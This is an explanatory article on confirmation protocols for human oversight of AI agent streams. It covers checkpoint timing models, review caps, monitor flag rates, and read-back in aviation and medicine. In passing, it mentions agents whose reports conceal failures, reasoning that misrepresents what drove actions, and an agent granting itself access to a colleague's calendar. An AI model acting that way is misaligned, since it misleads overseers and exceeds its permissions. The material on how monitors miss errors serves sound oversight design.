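# Confirmation protocols for human oversight of continuous AI output

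## What a continuous stream of AI output is and why it is hard to check

A confirmation protocol is a set of rules for when a person checks a machine's output, what the person looks at, and what happens to the output in the meantime. Air traffic control has long had similar rules for spoken instructions. AI systems need different ones because many now produce text, speech or actions with no natural end, and the text arrives faster than anyone can read it.

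Older rules for checking mostly assume an episodic message, such as a letter, a radio call or a single chatbot answer. The message ends, and the sender waits for a reply. Much software works the same way. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) explains that a client of a network service usually sends a request, the service responds, and control returns to the client, which keeps the initiative. An AI agent, in Foster's account, is a language model inside a persistent loop that accumulates information, decides when to act, and revises its course. Control need not return to the person at any particular point.

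A stream is output that keeps arriving with no fixed end. To check it, someone has to divide it into units, which are pieces that a person checks as one item, such as an action, a paragraph or a finished subtask. The size of the units affects what a checker can notice. Someone who checks file deletions one at a time may find each one harmless, even when forty in a row would look like a mistake if checked as one unit.

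### Agents, live speech and written reasoning

Of the kinds of AI output stream, an agent's actions have the most direct consequences. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, define an agent by a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools and observes the outcome. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. A coding agent trying to fix a failing test may repeat this loop for hours, reading files, editing one, running the test and editing again. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what a supervisor would have to follow: the reasoning, the choice of tools, the instructions passed to each tool, the plans, the exchanges with other components, and the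 content itself. The possible harms they list include silent deletion of files, unauthorised payments and the exposure of private data.

Live speech is much slower, but it is hard to check because listeners have little control over its pace. *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert's 2019 review of research on reading speed, gives the rate of audiobook narration as 140 to 180 words a minute. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which comprehension held up at rates as high as 275 words a minute, though Brysbaert mentions an experiment in which listeners understood less of a formal lecture as soon as the experimenters sped it up. A reviewer with a recording could therefore get through one voice's output faster than it was spoken, but a live listener cannot. Brysbaert points out that readers set their own pace and can return to a passage they misunderstood, whereas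 listeners have little control over either. A live listener who stops to think about a doubtful phrase misses the next one. Live translation is harder still to check, because the person who depends on it usually does not know the original language and so cannot compare the two.

Many models also write out their reasoning, often called "chain of thought", on the way to an answer or an action. This reasoning is long and may not be a true record of what led to the output, although its plain prose makes it look like the easiest of these streams to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions. A reader could therefore find no fault in the reasoning and still learn little about the model's behaviour.

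### What goes missing when output has no end

A person can check an episodic message when it ends. A continuous stream has no natural stopping point, so the designer has to create checkpoints, where the system prompts a person to check the output so far. Reid and colleagues note that the harness can include approval checkpoints, which govern how independently an agent may act. Every checkpoint takes time, and too many of them leave the person little time for other work.

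The checker also has to judge unfinished work. The reviewer of a finished report can compare its conclusion with its evidence, but with a stream, whether a step is an error may depend on steps that haven't happened yet. For example, an agent that drops a database table may or may not be about to rebuild it from a backup. Even the output already produced can be hard to recover because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, the relevant details are scattered across components that can change or disappear.

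The most serious loss is the time to check output before it takes effect. The commit point is the moment after which an output has an effect that nobody can easily undo. A letter reaches it when it is posted, usually after the writer has read it several times. An agent with access to an email account reaches one every time it sends a message, and live speech reaches one when the listener hears the words and believes them. Foster points out that agents consume real resources and produce effects that may be difficult or impossible to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that assessment has to happen in real time, because no test before release can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. That seems right for payments and published messages, but too strong for much ordinary work. For example, an edit to a file under version control can wait until the evening for review, because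 the old version stays available.

### Receipt, confirmation and verification

Receipt, confirmation and verification are easy to confuse. Receipt means only that the output reached the person, on a screen or through a loudspeaker. Confirmation is a recorded human response that lets output stand or an action proceed, whether or not the person examined the output. Verification means comparing the output with evidence that could show it to be wrong.

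Suppose an agent proposes to delete 400 files from a folder named "old". Receipt occurs when the request appears on the user's screen, and confirmation when the user clicks "allow". Verification would mean opening the folder, or searching the rest of the project for anything that still depends on those files. The system's log will contain the click whether or not the user verified the request, so a year of careful checking and a year of reflexive clicking can leave identical records. This matters because people who approve request after request tend to stop reading them closely.

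Evidence used for verification should also come from outside the thing being checked. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct once it passed its automated tests. The same paper cites cases in which agents' reports concealed failures. Comparing an agent's actions with its own summary can reveal contradictions, but not errors that appear in both.

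### Counting what a checker catches

Three rates describe how well any human or automatic checker performs. Prevalence is the share of units that are wrong or harmful. The detection rate is the share of those units that the checker catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound units that the checker flags. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical case in which a reviewer has looked at all 10,000 actions an agent has taken.

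| | Wrong actions | Sound actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Let through | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is 1% (100 of 10,000), the detection rate is 80% (80 of 100), and the false alarm rate is 5% (495 of 9,900). This is a good reviewer by most standards, but only 80 of the 575 flags, about one in seven, mark a real error.

The reason is that sound actions vastly outnumber wrong ones, so that a small rate of mistakes on the sound ones still produces a large pile. With *p* for prevalence, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

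*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If prevalence falls to 0.1% and the reviewer stays just as good, the share of flags that are correct drops to about 1.6%, or one in 63. A reviewer's flags are therefore less likely to be correct when the agent is safer.

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a reviewer who approved all 10,000 actions without reading them would be right 99% of the time and have a detection rate of zero.

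### How far a stream outruns a reader

The table applies only to a reviewer who looks at everything. A person can do this only if the stream is slow enough, and a rough calculation shows how much more the stream produces than a person can review.

Language models produce text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. Assuming a stream of 100 tokens a second and an average of 0.75 English words per token, a model produces 75 words a second, or 4,500 words a minute. This rate scales in proportion to either assumed figure.

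Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. This is lower than the commonly cited figure of 300, which he attributes partly to early studies that used short, easy texts. At 238 words a minute, the stream runs about 19 times as fast as its reader. One person reads about 114,000 words in an eight-hour shift without a break, while the stream produces 6.48 million words in a full day. That person reads 1.8% of the output, and reading all of it would take 57 such shifts every day. The stream would have to slow to about five tokens a second for an average reader to keep up.

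Faster reading closes little of this gap. Brysbaert cites a review of speed-reading research which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. The stream runs at more than four times that rate.

Checking is slower than reading. Some of the older tests in Brysbaert's review come close to a checking task, because readers had to mark a word that did not fit in each paragraph. On the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, one of these, students read about 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those speeds, the stream is 29 to 35 times too fast. The students also knew that every paragraph contained exactly one fault, towards the end, and a reviewer of an AI system never has that much information. The calculation also does not account for the decline of attention over a long shift.

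A reader can catch errors only in the part of the stream they read. If errors are spread evenly through the stream, someone who reads 1.8% of it and catches 80% of the errors in that part catches about 1.4% of all the errors.

The calculation overstates the output of a typical single agent, which spends much of its time waiting for tools to finish. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of staff at the company that develops the Claude models, found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. At Brysbaert's average speed, half of a forty-hour week comes to about 286,000 words, which the stream in the example would produce in a little over an hour. The real volume was therefore far below the theoretical one, but still more than employees could read alongside their other work.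 Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for agent output, and they report that employees have started building tools to make the agents' work visible.

### The present scale

Companies that use agents heavily run many of them at once. Anthropic published figures on its own operations in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. Checking each one for ten seconds would occupy about 17,000 people full time.

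An automatic monitor, rather than a person, screened every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A separate system examined the agents' activity afterwards. According to Mint, it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

One in 47,000 is the rate of flags, the top row of the table, and it includes both real catches and false alarms, so it isn't the prevalence of harmful actions. The bottom row is missing, so nobody can tell from these numbers how many harmful actions the monitor let through. They are also Anthropic's figures about itself, although it plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

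The volume has grown quickly. By August 2026 the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working about six hours for every hour of human work, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to one in the research organisations. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, using the company's stock market filing, that daily new code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the agents and is also their keenest user. Most organisations have far fewer agents and probably far less monitoring.

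### What a protocol has to settle

Foster argues that overseeing agents is a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing older software was a matter of issuing commands. A confirmation protocol is one way to allocate that attention. It has to define the unit, place the checkpoints with the commit points in mind, and say which units go to a person, which go to an automatic filter, and which nobody will examine. For units that go to a person, it specifies what the screen shows besides the output, and whether the reviewer must respond with a click, a restatement of the instruction in their own words, or a note of the evidence consulted. It needs a way to stop the stream between checkpoints and a way to measure the detection rate, such as planting known errors in the queue. It also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the reviewer is at lunch while the agent is waiting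 to send a payment, somebody should have decided beforehand whether the system will pay or hold when the time limit expires.

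## Choosing when to pause a stream for confirmation

A designer can cut a stream into units by time, by step, by subtask or at commit points, and each choice hides different errors.

Pausing at fixed time intervals suits live speech and running logs, which have no obvious steps to count. The organiser of an interpreted meeting might stop every ten minutes so that a bilingual colleague can confirm the gist. For an agent, elapsed time is a poor guide to how much there is to check, because the agent may take three actions in ten minutes or three hundred. A timed pause can also stop the agent halfway through a change, when the work looks more broken than it is.

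Dividing the stream by step means checking each click, command or file edit, which exposes errors that a longer unit would hide. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Users Check?* that the most frequent error among the agents they observed was a mismatch between the action listed and the action carried out. In one case, the list recorded a click on July 4th while the screen showed July 9th. A person who saw that step beside its screenshot could catch the error at once. But someone who looks at single steps can miss a pattern across them, such as the forty deletions in the earlier example. Checking every step also takes a lot of time, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

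The end of a subtask, such as a completed hotel booking, is a natural place to pause because the reviewer has a meaningful result to judge and less half-finished work to keep in mind. Toueg and Babaoğlu's *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* studies when a long-running program should save its state, and it allows saves only at the boundaries between tasks, where the program has less to save. But pausing only at the end of a subtask hides the steps the agent took to get there. The booking may be correct even though the agent gave itself access to a colleague's calendar along the way.

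A check at a commit point comes while the person can still prevent the harm, but it leaves everything between commit points unexamined. An agent could work for four hours on a misconceived plan without doing anything irreversible. The harness also has to recognise the commit point, which is difficult if the agent sends emails through a script it wrote. Most agents therefore need two kinds of pause, one at commit points to prevent harm and another between them to limit wasted work.

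### Prompts that stop the agent and notices that do not

A message from an agent to a person may or may not stop the agent's work. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for such messages, defines four types.

| Message type | Typical use | What the agent does meanwhile | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Transferring money, deleting a file | Stops at once | Allow or deny |
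| Clarification | Choosing between two plausible options | Pauses the current thread of work | One of the options |
| Solicitation | Asking for a missing file or access key | Waits for the item | The item |
| Notification | Reporting progress or completion | Carries on | None required |

Only the permission message counts as an approval prompt here. A notification shows at most that someone received it, so a log of notifications is not evidence that anyone agreed to anything.

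Under the A2H proposal, an agent contacts a person when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has reached its step limit. The confidence trigger is the weakest because an agent that is confidently wrong will not activate it. Liang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with one simulated case in which an agent repairs a faulty online service. The agent asks an engineer which of two configuration files to change, makes the change, and then pauses for permission before restarting the live system. Pausing there is sensible because the edited file does not affect customers until the restart. A single scripted case cannot show how often the triggers would activate in real use or how many errors they would miss.

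People take minutes or hours to answer, so a blocking prompt also needs a plan for the wait. The agent can stay loaded and keep checking for a response, which ties up computing resources but lets it continue immediately. Alternatively, it can save its state, shut down, and restart when the answer arrives. This uses fewer resources during long waits, but circumstances may change before the agent restarts. For example, if someone approves a payment six hours after the request, a colleague may already have paid the invoice. The agent should check that the facts behind the request still hold before it acts.

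Commercial systems already have pauses of this kind. OpenAI designed Operator, an early browser agent, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can request a yes or no, or hand control back so the person can change the details before the action runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject each tool call that the developer's policy selects. Editing is useful because many proposed actions are nearly right, and a reviewer who can only approve or reject may let a small mistake through to avoid a delay.

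An agent can keep working during a check if the work under review is reversible. Supercomputers can also keep running a program while saving its state, and *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) represents the program's speed during the save as a number from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). An agent that keeps working while its user reads loses no running time, but it may be building on an error that the user is about to find, and it will then have to redo that work too.

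### Zhou and colleagues' model of when to check

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise real agents, including Manus and ChatGPT Agent, on five tasks ranging from booking a hotel to making onion soup in the video game *Overcooked*. On four of the tasks, participants checked the work only at the end, as with most commercial agents, and seven of the eight were dissatisfied with this arrangement. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even when they could take control at any moment.

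The participants' behaviour followed a cycle that the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. The user compares the final screen with what they wanted. If the screen is wrong, they go through the history from the beginning until they find the first wrong step. They tell the agent how to fix that step, then wait while it redoes everything from there. All 40 trials began with confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 reached correction.

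The model uses this cycle to work out which checkpoints cost the user least time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The check takes time *c*. If all the steps since *i* are right, the user moves on to the rest of the plan. If step *m* is the first wrong one, the user inspects each step from *i* + 1 to *m*, taking time *g* for each, and the agent redoes each step from *m* to *j*, taking time *r* for each. The user then continues from step *m* − 1, the last good one. The expected time is

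*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*g* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

Here *P* is the probability that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right, *F*(*m*) is the probability that *m* is the first wrong one, and the sum covers every *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*i*), the lowest expected time from step *i* to the end, is the smallest *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible positions *j* of the next check. *V* is zero after the final check because no work remains, so a computer can work backwards from there to the start. Toueg and Babaoğlu used the same technique, dynamic programming, for their chain of tasks. The calculation leaves out the time the user spends explaining a correction, because each error needs a correction under any schedule.

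In the paper's example, an agent has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and each check, inspection and redone step takes one unit of time. Working backwards gives *V*(4) = 1.53, *V*(3) = 2.39, *V*(2) = 3.22 and *V*(1) = 5.48. If the first check comes after step 2, then

*V*(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.3 × (1 + 2 + *V*(0)) + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + 5.48).

The 0.49 is the chance that both steps are right, the 0.3 that step 1 is wrong, and the 0.21 that step 2 is the first wrong one. *V*(0) appears on both sides because an error in step 1 sends the user back to the start. Solving for *V*(0) gives 7.51 units. A first check after step 1 would raise the total to 7.77, and one after step 3 would raise it to 8.00. The best schedule is therefore to check after step 2 and, if all is well, not again until the end. Checking after every step would take 8.96 units, and checking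 only at the end would take 9.68. The extra check comes after step 2 because the first two steps are the least reliable.

### The experiment and the assumptions behind it

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in three domains: an eight-step shopping task, a twelve-step image edit and a sixteen-step *Overcooked* game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The extra checks took time, but each was 38% quicker on average because the user had less to review. The agent also had less work to redo.

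The effect of intermediate checks on time depended heavily on where the error was. They reduced time by about 29% when the error was early and about 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error was late.

The time saving for ordinary users would probably be less than 13.54%, because every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and an extra check would only add time to those runs. People also cannot have spent all of the recorded time waiting, because six trials at the overall average of 247 seconds would take about 25 minutes, but sessions lasted about 15.

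The experiment shows that some intermediate checking is better than none, but it doesn't show how much the exact positions of the checks matter. In separate simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best policy that placed the same number of checks at random. When steps are alike, most of the benefit seems to come from checking about the right number of times. Placement matters more when some steps are much less reliable than others, and in another simulation the model's schedule concentrated checks around a group of error-prone steps.

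The model assumes that an output is clearly right or wrong. In the study of eight people, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport connections, and participants could not decide whether that was an error. For a choice like this, the user can only state a preference, ideally before the agent plans the rest of the trip around the hotel.

The model also assumes that users judge correctly, but participants failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials. In three of those, they noticed that something had gone wrong but could not find the first wrong step, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. A missed error is especially damaging because the model treats every step before a successful check as verified, so nobody is asked to check those steps again. The model also assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake,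 but a coding agent that runs its tests often does, so the participants' expectation was reasonable.

The remaining assumptions are that the plan is finite and that only the user's time matters. Zhou and colleagues let the computer recalculate the schedule when the plan changes and adjust the success rates as evidence comes in, but the calculation must still start from the plan's last step. They also acknowledge that errors can cost money or cause irreversible harm, and suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions as future work.

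### An interval for a stream with no end

A stream without a last step needs a simpler calculation. The following is an approximation, which treats all steps as alike and errors as rare. Let *c* be the time one check takes, *q* the probability that a step is wrong, and *d* the time needed to diagnose and redo one step (a cost here, not the detection rate of the earlier formula). A check every *n* steps costs *c*/*n* per step. An error occurs on average halfway between checks, so the expected cost of repair per step is *qdn*/2. The total is

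*c*/*n* + *qdn*/2,

which is lowest when the two parts are equal, at *n* = √(2*c*/(*qd*)).

If a check takes 30 seconds, one step in a hundred is wrong, and diagnosing and redoing the work takes 15 seconds a step, the best interval between checks is 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, seconds per step | Repair, seconds per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.00 | 0.38 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
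| 20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 80 | 0.38 | 6.00 | 6.38 |

An interval that is twice or half the best one takes only 25% more time per step. Few organisations know their agents' error rates accurately, but a designer who misjudges *q* by a factor of two ends up only about 6% above the shortest time. The approximation is also close to the model it simplifies. For an endless run of identical steps, with the 15 seconds split evenly between diagnosis and redoing, Zhou and colleagues' recursion gives the same interval of 20 and a slightly longer time of 3.26 seconds a step.

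Because the best checking frequency scales with the square root of the error rate, an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors still needs checking a tenth as often. The best interval is shorter when reviewers miss errors. If each check catches only 80% of the errors present, and later checks can still catch the rest, the average error lasts for three-quarters of an interval instead of half, and the best interval falls from 20 steps to about 16.

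Computer engineers have used the same formula for half a century. A long program that crashes must restart from its last saved state, so its operators weigh the time spent saving against the work they might lose. Young showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) that the best interval between saves is the square root of twice the saving time multiplied by the average time between failures. For one IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, the best interval was roughly 21 minutes. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues derive the result more briefly in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) by adding the time spent on saves to the average loss of half an interval per failure. The formula for agents follows from Young's if the interval is *nd* seconds long and errors are *d*/*q* seconds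 apart.

Young assumed that operators notice a failure as soon as it happens, whereas an agent that has made a mistake usually keeps going until a check reveals the problem. The formula is the same because the average loss is half an interval in both cases.

Some errors go undetected at the next check, as when a wrong exchange rate shows up only in the final total. Researchers disagree about how this delay in detection affects the best interval between checks. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) concludes that Young's formula remains a good first approximation however long the delay, because the delay adds the same loss whatever the interval. Saxena and colleagues find that when the delay is longer than the usual interval, the best interval is slightly longer than the delay. Their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so it treats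 a delay shorter than one interval as causing no loss, which probably explains the difference. The 2013 result seems the better guide. Saxena and colleagues also recommend keeping more than one saved state, which is good advice for agents too, since the most recent state may already contain the error.

### Irreversible actions need a check beforehand

The interval formula assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step with a known amount of effort. The agent can't redo a message that a customer has already read, so no value of *d* applies. Both the formula and Zhou and colleagues' model also place the check after a step has run, which is too late for a payment even if every step is checked.

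Whether to pause before an irreversible action depends on that action alone. A check is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose an agent proposes a payment of £5,000 and one such payment in a hundred is wrong, so the expected loss is £50. A reviewer paid £30 an hour who spends thirty seconds on the check costs 25 pence, and catching only half of the errors would still save £25 per payment on average. The same comparison rules out prompts for trivial actions such as a web search, which leaves a permanent record on someone else's server but is rarely worth a reviewer's attention.

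Published descriptions of agents seldom make clear where confirmation checkpoints occur. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers, and found that only 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed, while 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did. They chose documents rich in technical detail and note that undisclosed controls may exist, so the figures describe what outsiders can see, not how many agents lack checkpoints. They also argue that a checkpoint after a payment or a delivered message records consent too late.

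Designers can often reduce the number of these prompts by delaying the commit point. An agent can hold its emails in an outbox for an hour, move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or edit a copy of a database. The reviewer can then examine several actions together, and the interval formula applies again until the hour is up or the copy replaces the original.

A prompt at a commit point should also cover the work that led to it. For example, a request to send an invoice may be sensible even if the amount is wrong because of a mistake thirty steps earlier. If the reviewer also examines those steps, the count towards the next regular check can restart at the commit point. The section on read-back between people and AI agents covers what the prompt should show.

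### A cap on unreviewed output

An interval sets how often checks are due, but does not ensure that a reviewer is free to do them. If an agent produces 60 units an hour and the reviewer can examine 40, the backlog grows by 20 units an hour. After eight hours, 160 units are waiting, and the reviewer will not reach the newest for another four hours, by which time later work may depend on it.

A cap limits how many units can await review at once. When the backlog reaches the cap, the agent pauses until the reviewer has finished some of it. With a cap of 30, the agent in this example runs without pausing for an hour and a half and then slows to the reviewer's pace of 40 units an hour. No unit waits more than 45 minutes, which is the cap divided by the reviewer's hourly rate.

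With the cap, the agent produces 350 units in eight hours instead of 480. The reviewer examines 320 units in either case, so nobody would have checked the lost units that day. The loss matters if the organisation uses unreviewed work, and checking a sample may then be a better choice than the cap.

The cap on unreviewed output should be larger than the interval between checks, or the agent will reach it before each check is due. A cap of twice the interval lets the agent produce one batch while the reviewer examines the previous one. The cap does not replace the check before a commit point, since the agent could still send 30 unreviewed emails under a cap of 30. Live speech cannot be paused for review, but a broadcaster can delay transmission by a few seconds and cut the sound before it airs.

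A cap on unreviewed work also puts pressure on the reviewer to approve it, because the agent is visibly idle and one click will restart it. The system should therefore never approve units automatically when a time limit expires, which would shrink the displayed backlog without reducing the amount of unchecked work. It can instead hold the work, pass it to another reviewer or give the agent a separate task.

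## Read-back in aviation and medicine

Pilots and hospital staff often repeat spoken instructions to the person who gave them. This repetition, called a read-back, lets the sender compare the repeated message with what they meant. The sender's comparison, called the hear-back, sometimes fails. Aviation has better records than medicine of how often this happens, because air traffic control keeps recordings that others can check afterwards.

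### One clearance through the loop

A clearance is an instruction or permission from an air traffic controller to a pilot. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) includes a transcript of one that took two attempts. The controller told an airline crew to fly heading 180, join an airway, resume their own navigation and descend to 12,000 feet. The pilot read back a heading of 120, probably taking the digits from the altitude, and asked whether to stop at 16,000 feet or 12,000. The controller noticed the wrong heading and repeated both numbers, and the pilot read them back correctly.

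A controller normally accepts a correct read-back by saying nothing more about it, so the pilot hears the same silence when the controller has missed an error. In another exchange from the same recordings, a controller cleared an aircraft to 12,000 feet and the pilot read back 2,000. The controller's next message gave only the local altimeter setting, which the pilot had no way to distinguish from approval.

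### What pilots must read back

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, requires pilots to read back the parts of a spoken clearance that affect safety. These include the route, the runway in use, and any clearance to enter, cross, take off from, land on or hold short of a runway. Pilots must also read back altitudes, headings, speeds, altimeter settings and the transponder codes that identify aircraft on radar. The controller must listen to the read-back and correct any discrepancy at once. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises pilots in flight to read back altitudes, headings and runway assignments, and tells controllers to obtain a read-back of any instruction to hold short of a runway.

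"Roger" does not meet these requirements because it means only that the speaker has received the last transmission. A pilot who misheard the heading can still say it sincerely. One pilot in Cardosi's recordings answered "roger" to a change of radio frequency and then had to call back to ask what the frequency was.

In practice, the use of read-back varies with the setting and can improve over time. In Cardosi's *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1994), pilots gave the controllers who handle take-offs and landings a full read-back of 28% of messages and a partial one of 37%. They answered another 27% with only an acknowledgement and 7% with a click of the microphone button. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix report that full read-backs to approach controllers, who guide aircraft into and out of the area around an airport, rose from 60% in a 1996 study to more than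 82% in 2004.

### How often pilots and controllers make mistakes

That earlier figure comes from *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996). As in the en-route and tower studies, former controllers and pilots listened to tapes from busy and moderately busy periods and noted every read-back that differed from the instruction. This let them count the errors that controllers missed as well as those that controllers caught. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise on recordings from June 2016.

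| Setting | Hours of tape | Clearances or other substantive messages | Read-back errors | Errors the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, eight US centres (1993) | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Tower, ten airports (1994) | 48 | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Approach control, eight facilities (1996) | 48 | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| En route, Kansas City (2016) | 10 | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

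Fewer than 1% of messages led to a read-back error in any setting, but controllers missed 44 of the 136 errors, a detection rate of 68%. That left about one undetected error per 500 messages. The difference between the 1993 en-route figure and the approach figure is unlikely to be due to sampling error, but the tower and Kansas City samples contain too few errors to be ranked reliably. Other estimates of communication errors are higher. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), a paper on automatic transcription of air traffic radio, cites a range from one in 100 communications to one in 16.

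The detection rate covers only errors that pilots spoke aloud. If a pilot mishears a clearance and answers "roger", the controller has no read-back to check. The share of mishearings that controllers catch is roughly the share of messages that pilots read back multiplied by the share of wrong read-backs that controllers notice. For the 1993 en-route sample this gives 0.83 × 0.89, or 74%, and for the towers 0.65 × 0.63, or 41%. The calculation assumes that mishearings are equally common with and without a read-back and, more generously, that a partial read-back always includes the misheard item.

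The analysts heard no consequences from most of the missed errors, partly because each tape covered only one controller for an hour. In one tower recording, though, the controller missed an error and later had to correct the aircraft's course. The controller had told a departing pilot to turn right to heading 135, named runway 12, cleared the aircraft for take-off and mentioned other traffic. The pilot read back a heading of 120, apparently turning the runway number into a heading. Cardosi suggests that the unusual order of the message, with the heading before the runway and the take-off clearance, may have contributed to both the pilot's error and the controller's failure to catch it.

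### Read-back in hospitals

In 2006 the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory described a new safety goal from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. Anyone who receives an order or test result by voice should write it down or enter it into a computer, read it back, and get confirmation from the sender. *Tool*, a guide from AHRQ, the US healthcare quality agency, illustrates the same steps with a falling blood pressure. One team member calls out the reading, another repeats the numbers, and the first replies "Correct."

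The sender's final "correct" improves on the aviation loop because the receiver can notice if it is missing. It doesn't prove that the sender listened carefully, since people can say "correct" out of habit.

The best-known measurement of read-back concerns laboratories that telephone urgent results to wards and clinics. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, asked the recipients of 822 such calls at three healthcare organisations to repeat the message. The callers corrected 29 errors, or 3.5% of calls, and physicians had the highest error rate, with six in 95 calls. Each read-back took an average of 12.8 seconds. Together they took just under three hours, or about six minutes for each error corrected, which is little time if even a few of the errors would have affected treatment.

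However, these figures do not give a detection rate, because Barenfanger and colleagues counted only the errors that callers noticed and had no independent listener to count the ones they missed. If laboratory callers were no better than the controllers in the table, the 29 corrections would imply about 14 more errors that went uncorrected. This is only a guess, because a caller with the result on a screen has an easier task than a controller handling many aircraft.

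The use of read-back also varies among laboratories. CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* reports that 96% of calls about critical values at 121 institutions included a read-back. In a 2015 survey of Nigerian laboratories, *Critical values notification* found a read-back policy at only 9 of the 38 that telephoned such results. Neither figure shows how well anyone compares the repeated message with the original.

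In emergency teams, the same practice is called closed-loop communication. One team member calls out a message, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms the repetition. Boyd, Cumin and colleagues found a benefit in simulations (*Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, 2014). According to *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* (2024), trauma teams often have 7 to 12 members, and hospitals without a dedicated trauma centre often assemble them as needed. In a group of that size, a repetition also shows who has taken on the order. A bare "yes" or "OK" can show that too, but like "roger", it doesn't show whether the receiver heard the order correctly.

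Not every study of emergency teams checks for the sender's confirmation. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* counted the loop as closed if someone audibly repeated the order, so a team could score well even if the doctor never listened to the repetition. Evidence on patient outcomes is even harder to interpret, because teams that repeat orders may also be better trained in other ways.

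### When read-back works

Short messages help both the receiver and the sender. In the 1993 en-route study, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors. Cardosi and colleagues also cite a flight simulation in which pilots made more errors after one message with four commands than after two messages with two commands each. Long messages also make it harder for the sender to catch errors in the read-back. One en-route controller gave an altitude, an altimeter setting and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back the wrong altimeter setting and a speed of 300 knots. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last in the read-back, but missed the wrong speed.

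Message length matters less when the receiver can predict the content. Pilots made few extra errors on longer tower messages, and none when reading back messages with nine or more pieces of information. Cardosi thinks the pilots were probably prepared for these messages, since much of what tower controllers say follows standard procedures. The advice to keep messages short therefore applies most strongly to instructions the receiver does not expect.

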